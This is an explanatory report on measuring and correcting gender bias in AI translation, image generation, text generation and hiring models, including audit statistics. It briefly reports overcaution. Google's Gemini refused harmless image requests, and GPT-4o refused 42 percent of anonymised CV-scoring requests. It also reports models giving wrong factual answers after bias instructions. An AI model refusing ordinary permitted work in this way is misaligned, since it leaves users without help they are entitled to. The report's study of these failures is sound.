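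More pessimistically, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to change its behaviour after fine-tuning. Skews in the fine-tuning data explained most of the differences in final bias. If the biographies used for fine-tuning contain few female surgeons, the model learns again to associate surgeons with men.

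That makes the fine-tuning data the more promising place to intervene, but Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to how often words occur together in those data were ineffective in a pretrained model. This suggests that rebalancing a small data set won't eliminate the problem.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how people adapt the model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) studied models adapted only through instructions and examples. For gender, the original model's bias correlated strongly with the bias in the prompted model's answers, even when the examples changed. Prompting involves no fine-tuning data that could teach a new association or weaken an old one, so the pretrained model matters more. The correlation doesn't prove that fixing the original model would fix the answers, but it makes this more plausible than Steed and colleagues' results do for fine-tuned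 classifiers.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It trained a correction on the base versions of Llama and Mistral, then added the same correction to the instruction-following versions. Bias fell sharply in those versions too, with a minor loss in language modelling. The paper predicts that any model fine-tuned from a corrected base would be essentially unbiased, but its experiment didn't test this, because it added the correction after fine-tuning, when no further training could undo it.

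Fuentes and Mueller's comparison also suggests that general training in following instructions leaves much of the base model unchanged. This training usually raised the expertise scores but mostly kept the demographic groups in the same order, much as OLMo 3 kept its ranking of occupations. It covers thousands of topics, whereas fine-tuning on biographies repeats one link between gender and work. Developers who fine-tune a model for a single task should therefore start with the data for that task, while those who only write prompts should choose or correct the model itself.

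### Where gender has to stay

Some tasks can't be done properly without information about gender. By the World Health Organization's thresholds, a man has anaemia if his blood contains less than 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre, while the threshold for a woman who isn't pregnant is 120. A result of 125 therefore indicates anaemia only if the patient is a man. If a fairness correction removes information about the patient's sex, the model must apply one threshold to both, so it will either miss some anaemic men or misdiagnose some healthy women.

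Understanding language also depends on knowing about gender. In "Mary phoned John because she was late", readers know who was late only because they know that Mary is usually a woman's name. A chat model with all gender information erased could only guess who was late.

The problem is larger in Spanish, where a tired nurse is *cansada* or *cansado* depending on the nurse's gender, and even the word for "table" is feminine. Swapping "she" for "he" also means changing articles and adjectives, and a gender direction calculated from Spanish text could mix people's gender with grammatical gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only English and left languages with grammatical gender to later research.

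Erasing a feature that a model relies on can damage the model. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed all linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model then needed 1.73 bits to encode each byte of text, up from 0.69, while removing random directions had no effect. Gender is a narrower feature in English, so erasing it would probably do less damage, but it could still do some.

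A developer can limit the damage by erasing gender only where a decision shouldn't depend on it. An employer could remove gender from the vectors that go into a CV classifier and leave it in the model that translates the CVs.

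## Changing the instructions or the output

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't change the model's training data or internal numbers. It can still change the model's instructions or process the answer before a user sees it. These corrections are cheap and easy to reverse, but they leave the association in the model.

### One sentence, two translations

Google Translate used to turn the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender, into "he is a doctor". In December 2018, Google began showing both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". It also began offering feminine and masculine translations of single English words, such as "surgeon", into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

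*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes how the system handled Turkish sentences that don't specify gender. One program identified these sentences, the translation model produced a feminine and a masculine version of each separately, and a final check compared the two. The versions often differed in more than gender, so the system failed to show a pair for up to 40 percent of the sentences that should have had one. The program that identified these sentences also needed a lot of training data for each new source language.

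In 2020 Google switched to a method that starts from a single translation:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual, for example as "he is a doctor".
2. It checks whether the translation states a gender that the original leaves open.
3. If so, a small second model rewrites the translation with the other gender.
4. The system shows both versions if they differ only in gender.

To train the second model, Google took a large collection of English sentences and had a program swap the pronouns. "Her" can correspond to "his", as in "her car", or to "him", as in "I saw her", so a language model picked the more plausible version. The finished model produces the requested gender 99 percent of the time.

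Johnson measures success by the drop in translations that add a gender the source sentence doesn't state. For Turkish, the 2018 method cut the initial number of such translations by 60 percent, and the 2020 method cut it by 95 percent. When the system shows a pair of translations, one feminine and one masculine, it is right to do so 97 percent of the time. These are Google's own figures, and Johnson gives no details of the test sentences.

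### Long texts and many people

According to Google's help page, Google Translate offers both feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feature doesn't work with every Google Translate option. In 2020 Google was planning to extend it to whole documents, which are harder because the choice of gender has to stay consistent. If a doctor is "she" in the first paragraph, the program has to identify the same doctor in the fourth and use "she" again.

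Sentences about several people cause a different problem. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to produce a Greek version of a sentence about six people entering a bar. The translation made the doctor, CEO and plumber men and the nurse, secretary and cleaner women. Since each person could be a man or a woman, the sentence has 64 (2⁶) equally valid combinations of masculine and feminine forms.

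Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues then tested six systems, including Google Translate and Claude 3.5, on 9,805 short English texts. The texts cover all 436 occupations in an international classification and never reveal the worker's gender. The systems left the worker's gender unspecified in fewer than 15 percent of their French and Greek translations. On average, they gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80 percent of the texts, and gave 293 of those the same gender every time. The results differed little between stories, news reports and conversations.

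Most of these choices were masculine. The study measures the skew as

(*p* − *r*) / *r*,

where *p* is the share of masculine forms in the translations and *r* is the share in the baseline. Google Translate scored 0.92 in French against an equal split, which means that it chose the masculine about 96 percent of the time, since (0.96 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.92. Most systems made administrative secretaries masculine in over 80 percent of the French texts, although more than 90 percent of these workers in France are women. Nurses and midwives were among the few occupations that all the systems usually made feminine.

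None of these translations is wrong by itself, because the English allows either gender. The problem is a preference for masculine forms across many translations, which a user who checks one sentence at a time would probably not notice. This preference persists in newer models. Murillo and colleagues found it in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and *ConGA* (2026) reports it for two other systems translating from English.

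### Show both, write neutrally or ask

A translation program can avoid guessing in three ways, and the six people in the bar illustrate what each would involve.

| Option | Result for the six people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show every version | 64 translations | Practical only for one or two people |
| Use neutral wording | One translation | Longer or less natural sentences |
| Ask the user | One translation after up to six questions | Slow, and no help if the user doesn't know |

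Neutral wording suits long texts best because it works however many people the text mentions, but models are not yet reliable at it. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested how well five open models translate European Parliament sentences from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half the sentences stated a gender and half left it open. The models had to label each sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly.

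The models mostly labelled sentences well, but in many cases they wrote a neutral translation less than half the time after labelling a sentence "neutral". They did better when the prompt included guidelines, such as using collective nouns and avoiding the masculine for people in general, and the larger models improved most. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, seems to have labelled sentences by checking for words such as "he" and "her" and treating gender as unspecified if there were none. This works for isolated sentences, but it would fail in a document that had stated the person's gender a paragraph earlier.

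Neutral sentences can sound natural. In German, "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement) can replace the masculine "die Rentner" (pensioners). Other neutral wordings are awkward. One of Zahraei and Emami's test items mentions a Muslim king and a Christian queen, and the translation the pair count as correct continues "One is helpful and kind." Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" because it can be plural, and readers would take it here to mean both the king and the queen.

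Asking the user can give the most accurate translation, because the user may know who the people are. Slator's *Apple and USC Propose Solution for Gender Bias in Machine Translation* describes a similar 2024 proposal, in which the system finds each person whose gender is ambiguous and lets the user choose between the alternatives. If the user can choose separately for each person, six choices can identify any of the 64 translations. But a user translating a stranger's web page won't know the answers, and there is no user to ask when software translates thousands of product reviews overnight.

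For a short sentence about one person, showing both versions is the best default. The user can read them at a glance, and Wang and colleagues, who developed the tests of difference awareness, favour this approach because it leaves the decision to the user. However, it covers only two genders, so someone writing about a non-binary person needs neutral wording.

### How far pictures depart from the workforce

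An image generator can't easily avoid choosing a gender, because a picture of a person usually suggests one. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 requests in July and August 2025. Each request described a person at work without stating a gender. In stereotypically male professions, men made up 93.0 percent of the people pictured and 81.1 percent of the American workforce in those professions. The corresponding figures were 68.3 and 49.8 percent in professions with no strong stereotype, and 22.5 and 17.0 percent in stereotypically female ones.

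A general lean towards men fits all three results better than Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify stereotypes. The models did amplify the stereotype for male professions, but for female ones the pictures showed slightly too many men, which weakens the stereotype.

The models differed widely. Men appeared in 73.3 percent of Recraft V3's pictures, 66.7 percent of GPT Image 1's, 52.0 percent of Imagen 4's and 46.7 percent of Gen-4's. With about 75 pictures per model, each figure could be off by about 11 percentage points. A model with an overall share near one half could still show mostly men in some professions and mostly women in others. Contreras's company makes the testing software, though a human reviewer agreed with its judgment on 135 of 140 pictures.

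*Newer Is Not Fairer* gives results for individual occupations, but only from older models. It covers four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, with 100 pictures per occupation from each. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the four versions.

| Occupation | Women in the American workforce | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% |
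| Librarian | 84% | 21–67% |
| Florist | 65% | 31–49% |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% |
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% |
| Firefighter | 8% | 0–6% |

The baseline for scientists ranges from physicists (about 20 percent women) to psychologists (about 75 percent). But even the highest share of women in the pictures is below the share among physicists. The models also showed most hair stylists as men, which no stereotype about hairdressing would explain.

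The average shortfall of women rose from 27.1 points in the oldest version to 27.6 and then 31.2 in the next two, before falling to 20.4 in the newest. The newest version was the most sensitive to wording, so asking for "a headshot" instead of "a photo" could noticeably change the share of women.

### Adding variety behind the scenes

A company can correct a skew by adding words to a request before the image generator receives it, usually without telling the user. If someone types "an engineer", the software might pass on "a woman engineer" in some cases, chosen at random. Suppose the generator draws women in a share *s* of its pictures and the company wants a share *t*. If the generator always obeys the added word, the software should add it to a share

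*q* = (*t* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

of the requests. For a generator that makes 3 percent of engineers women, matching a workforce share of 16 percent takes the extra word in about 13 percent of requests. An equal split takes it in about 48 percent.

The company has to set *q* separately for each occupation. If a generator already depicts 90 percent of nurses as women, adding "woman" to 48 percent of the requests would raise the share to about 95 percent.

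Adding variety to images without considering what the user asked for can backfire, as it did with Google's Gemini. Google launched image generation in the Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and suspended pictures of people about three weeks later. The images that caused the outcry included racially diverse Nazis, as Wang and colleagues recall. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world.

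Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. He added that the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He did not say whether the tuning changed the model or added hidden words to the requests. His examples concern ethnicity, but a rule about gender can fail in the same ways.

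What a variety rule should do depends on the request:

- **A generic request**, such as Raghavan's example of someone walking a dog, leaves gender open. The pictures should vary, in proportions that match a baseline the company has chosen.
- **A historical request** should follow the record. The first crew to land on the Moon were men, so every picture should show men. "A surgeon in London in 1850" names nobody, but the right baseline is the profession as it was then, when it was closed to women.
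- **A request that names a gender** should get that gender every time. This includes indirect signs, such as the pronoun in "a nurse with his patients".

Even a well-designed rule for generic requests may look like a failure to users, because each sees only a few pictures. If 16 percent of the engineers a generator depicts are women, a set of four pictures, each showing one engineer, will contain no women about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). A company that wants every user to see both men and women has to include both in each set, and will then show more women than their share of the workforce.

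The software must also identify which kind of request it has received, and it will sometimes be wrong. Google Translate shows a second version only when its checks succeed, so it more often omits a useful alternative than shows a wrong one. An image generator could likewise leave a request unchanged when the classification is uncertain. Those pictures would keep the usual skew, but the software would not add women to a historical scene that had none.

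### Telling a model not to stereotype

The simplest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". In 2023 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging results with such instructions in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. Larger models benefited more, which suggested that the method would improve as models grew. It also spared developers from retraining the model or spelling out what an unbiased answer would be.

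Leaving that undefined was a weakness. In later studies, such instructions made some models give wrong answers to factual questions about women's jobs, and instructions to be gender-neutral barely changed the scores models gave résumés.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* tested three instructions on eight models writing scripts for films, videos and podcasts. The instructions were to provide "diverse and balanced representation across genders", to avoid defaulting to a male protagonist, and to match the real demographics of the job in the country named. The first two produced too many women with every model except UlizaLlama3, the Swahili model trained on conversations with mothers. The third avoided this but did not reliably bring the scripts closer to what local people had said about who does each job.

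The paper also reports that asking for balance changed GPT-5.1's correlation with the local survey from 0.45 to −0.22. This is weaker evidence of failure than the overshoot, because a model that gave every role an equal split would also lose its correlation with the survey, and an equal split might be what the developer wanted. The researchers also did not test an unrelated instruction for comparison, so some of the change may come from the longer prompt.

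The overshoot probably occurs because a model writes each script separately, without access to the others, so it can't balance one protagonist against the next. If it responds to a request for balance by choosing a woman, it may do so every time. Software outside the model can keep count of the protagonists' genders or pick each one at random, then state the gender in the prompt. Models usually follow such a statement, as OLMo 3 did when Gadhia and colleagues specified the gender of the worker in a story.

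More specific instructions may work better than a general appeal to fairness. Savoldi and colleagues' guidelines specified which kinds of words to write and which to avoid. Models that received both the guidelines and the role of a specialist in gender-neutral language wrote neutrally more often than models that received neither. The study did not test a general appeal to fairness, so it can't show which works better. Still, a developer who wants a particular result has good reason to describe it in the instruction, because "unbiased" can mean several things.

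### When to leave gender open

Much of this evidence supports the rule that if the input leaves gender open, the output should too. Google's paired translations follow this rule, at least in short sentences. Nobody has to decide which associations are accurate, because the program doesn't choose a gender. The rule prevents errors about both male nurses and female doctors.

The rule is harder to follow in pictures and stories. A single portrait usually suggests a gender, so an image generator can keep gender open only by varying it across many pictures, and the company still has to choose a baseline for them. A short story can avoid gendered pronouns, but a long one would sound strained without them. If the gender matters to the user, a writing assistant can ask before it starts. Otherwise it can pick one, as long as it doesn't always pick the same one.

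Applying the rule too widely causes errors. A program that reads one sentence at a time may miss that an earlier sentence stated a person's gender, and replace a correct "she" with "they". Refusing to answer, as Gemini did with some harmless requests, doesn't keep gender open, because the user gets no answer at all. The rule also doesn't apply to questions about the groups themselves, so a program should answer yes when asked whether most American nurses are women.

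## Checking whether a correction worked

After any of these corrections, a developer needs evidence that people now receive better decisions or better text. A lower score on the test that prompted the correction is not enough, because debiased word vectors can pass that test and still contain stereotypes. A fuller check has four steps:

1. Test what people receive, such as the shortlist, the salary figure or the story, with the product's own prompts and languages.
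2. Calculate the results separately for each occupation, since opposite gaps can cancel in an average.
3. Run the same cases through the system before and after the correction, and compare both results with what people decide without the system.
4. Look for new errors about men as well as women, including refusals and wrong answers to factual questions.

Comparing a system with people shows whether it is worse than the human alternative, though people's judgments may be unfair too. For hiring, the field experiment by Avery and colleagues made this comparison directly. For text, *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the personality traits that six models attribute to men and women with human data from 48 countries. The range of stereotyping across models was about 2.5 times as wide as the range across countries. One model developed mainly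 for English reached five times the local human level when prompted in Korean, so a check in English alone could miss the worst results.

### Two corrections tested on the same CVs

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared two corrections with no correction. They put 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Without correction, applicants with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average.

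The first correction was to instruct the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender. The gap was still 0.14 points afterward, and the change was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021 points, so at best the instruction probably removed less than half of the gap. A different wording might work better.

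The second correction replaced the name with a placeholder, and the gap almost disappeared in four of the models. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because the man's and woman's applications differed only in the name, so removing it made the two prompts identical. (The models still gave different scores to 17 percent of these identical pairs, even with the randomness setting at zero.) The result shows that the name caused the gap, but not that deleting names would work on real CVs, which contain other signs of gender.

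The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder. A developer who measured only the gap between men and women would have missed this failure, since it affected both equally.

### How many cases an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases. With equal numbers of men and women, and pass rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed per gender is

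*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting a gap that exists.

Take the 4.8-point gap in pass rates that Elass and colleagues found in the most male-dominated jobs. If 50 percent of men and 45.2 percent of women pass, then

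*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2477) / 0.048² ≈ 1,700.

That is 1,700 men and 1,700 women in each occupation, or about 333,000 applications for the 98 occupations in their study.

An audit with 200 of each would detect this gap only about 16 percent of the time. Whenever it did, it would overstate the gap, because with so few cases a difference must be almost 10 points, twice the real gap, to be statistically significant.

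These figures assume that the men and women are different people, as in an employer's records. An audit experiment needs far fewer cases because it compares two versions of the same CV, one presented as a man's and one as a woman's, so the quality is the same in both. If the two versions get different decisions in 10 percent of pairs, about 330 pairs are enough to detect a 4.8-point gap.

Other checks need more cases. A true positive rate counts only qualified applicants, so if a fifth of applicants are qualified, detecting the same gap takes five times as many. Showing that a correction removed a 4.8-point gap takes about 3,400 people per gender before the correction and the same number after it, because both measurements are uncertain.

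Finding no significant gap does not prove that the correction worked. If exactly half of 1,700 men and half of 1,700 women pass, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval still allows a gap of 3.4 percentage points in either direction. To rule out gaps above 2 points, the audit would need about 4,800 men and 4,800 women. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers who check their own systems might start by assuming that the system is unfair and require evidence that it is fair.

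A fixed cutoff doesn't account for this uncertainty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that standard measures often flag small groups because of noise and miss real gaps in larger ones. The American guideline that treats a pass-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning has this problem. If men and women each have a 50 percent chance of passing, the women's pass rate will be less than 0.8 times the men's in about 23 percent of audits of 20 men and 20 women. The 4.8-point gap gives a ratio of 0.90, which would not trigger the warning even with a million applicants.

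### False alarms across many occupations

Checking each occupation separately also raises the risk of false alarms. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates audits of 26 groups, including cases in which the system harms none of them, so every flag is a false alarm. If an auditor tests 26 unharmed groups independently at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74 percent. With 98 occupations and no harm in any of them, the auditor should expect about five false alarms.

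The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to such audits, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that occupation and all those above it. This example uses invented p-values:

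| Occupation | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Mechanic | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Dental assistant | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Librarian | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Accountant | 0.600 | 0.05 |

Dental assistant is the last occupation whose p-value is within its limit, so the auditor flags the first three occupations, including mechanic. Without the procedure, the result for librarian would also count as significant.

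This protection makes real gaps harder to find. If only one of 98 occupations has a gap, its p-value must usually be below about 0.0005. Detecting the 4.8-point gap would then take about 4,000 people per gender instead of 1,700. An auditor who can't collect that many could combine similar occupations, such as all those with under 10 percent women, but should choose the groups before seeing the results. For groups chosen from the data, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend using one part of the data to choose them and the other to test them.

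### Women whose biographies read as feminine

A system can treat men and women equally on average and still disadvantage some women. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, studied this with the 397,340 biographies described earlier. They asked whether a classifier recognises women in male-dominated occupations more readily if their biographies resemble men's. They measured this in three steps:

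1. They removed names, pronouns and titles, and trained a program to tell women's biographies from men's. They gave both genders equal weight within each occupation, so that the program could not rely on occupation alone. Its output served as a score for how feminine a biography reads.
2. Within each occupation, they took only the women and ranked them twice, by this score and by the probability that the occupation classifier gave to their true occupation. A negative correlation between the rankings means that the classifier favours women whose biographies read as masculine.
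3. They compared these correlations across the 28 occupations with each occupation's share of women. A result near 1 means that the classifier favours masculine-sounding women most in the most male-dominated occupations, and feminine-sounding women most in the most female-dominated ones.

The femininity score was only moderately accurate, identifying the right gender for 68 percent of biographies. But how words influenced the score largely matched people's ratings of how masculine or feminine those words are, with a correlation of 0.68.

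The table shows results for classifiers that used averaged word vectors. The gap is an average difference between men's and women's true positive rates, and the last two columns give the result of the third step.

| Correction | Gap | Social norm bias | Without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the training data | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Adjust the thresholds afterwards | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
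| Train a separate classifier for each gender | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Add a fairness condition to the training | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Train against a program that guesses gender | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Adjusting the thresholds closed the gap completely but left exactly as much social norm bias as no correction, the most of any method. A new threshold changes how many women the classifier accepts, but not how it ranks them. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold raised the number of female surgeons found from 90 to 120 out of 150. The 30 it still missed had the lowest scores. If feminine wording lowers the score, many of them would be the women whose biographies read as most feminine.

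The results for BERT, a more advanced language model, are more reassuring. Social norm bias was between 0.46 and 0.48 for all three corrections tested, but fell close to zero when Cheng and colleagues excluded job-related words, so much of the apparent bias may have come from words that legitimately help identify an occupation. The measure shows how consistently the bias follows an occupation's gender makeup but doesn't count the women affected. An employer who adjusts thresholds should still compare the women the system accepts with the qualified women it misses.

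### Recommendation letters without names or pronouns

Wording can still indicate gender after the obvious signs are removed. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced the names with placeholders and changed every masculine word to its feminine equivalent, so that all the letters used "she". Then they trained three language models to identify the applicant's gender from the remaining text.

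The best of these, DistilBERT, was right for 63 percent of the letters. Always guessing "male" would have been right for 69 percent, because that share of the letters were about men. A fairer measure averages the success rates for women (40 percent) and men (74 percent). This gives 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the remaining cues were real but weak.

Words that indicated a woman included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children", while "military", "combat" and "humble" indicated a man. But single words are an unreliable guide. Masking "leadership" changed the model's answer from male to female nine times and from female to male three times, which suggests the word is a masculine cue, but it was slightly more typical of the women's letters.

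Alexander and colleagues then masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that most revealed gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's average success rate fell only from 57.3 to 56 or 57 percent, depending on how they chose the words. With about 900 test letters, such a small drop could be due to chance. Llama 2 fell to 50 percent, but its scores suggest it had started labelling almost every letter "male". The other two models still did better than guessing, so some gender cues remained.

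Masking had serious drawbacks for such a small gain. It left incomplete and ungrammatical sentences in the letters, which human reviewers might struggle to understand. It can also hide achievements, such as military service or humanitarian work, that may be good reasons to admit an applicant. The study had no data on admissions, so it can't show whether any of these cues affected a decision. For most employers, it makes more sense to test whether a cue changes the decision than to try to make gender impossible to guess.

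### Signs that a correction has failed

The average can improve while one occupation gets worse. The newest image generator in *Newer Is Not Fairer* came closest overall to the gender makeup of the workforce, but only 2 percent of its pilots were women, down from between 12 and 20 percent in the earlier versions. About 9 percent of American pilots are women. With 100 pictures per version, even a drop from 12 to 2 percent has a p-value of about 0.006. But pilots stood out among 20 occupations, and the chance that at least one would show such a difference by luck is about 10 percent. A new set of pictures of pilots could test whether the drop was due to chance.

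A correction can also overshoot, as instructions to balance film scripts did. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention the theory that women scored higher because post-training overcorrected for text that favours men, though their experiment can't test it. An auditor who checks only whether women still score lower would approve a system that marks men down. The formula for the number of cases works for bias against either gender, so the audit should check for both.

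Another sign is that the model now gets facts about men and women wrong, as some models did when told to avoid bias. Wang and colleagues also report that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women. A developer can ask the model the same factual questions before and after a correction, including some on topics where men and women do not differ.

A successful correction may stop working when the model changes. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had twelve models invent 10,000 people each and measured how closely gender was linked to occupation. The score fell from 0.995 for GPT-3.5 to 0.803 for GPT-4, then rose to 0.939 for GPT-4o, 0.998 for GPT-4.1 and 1.066 for GPT-5. Anything above 1 counts as very high. The measure ignores direction, so a model that reversed every stereotype would score just as high. A developer therefore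 also has to check which jobs the women and men get.

Switching to another company's model carries the same risk. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, and found that they differed in which gender they favoured and by how much. A correction can also work on one model and not on another. When Zhang and colleagues added a pair of worked examples to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.1 became better at recognising when a difference between groups matters. On two smaller Qwen models, the same method ranked below using no correction. Developers should therefore keep their test cases and run them again whenever the model, the prompt or the language changes.
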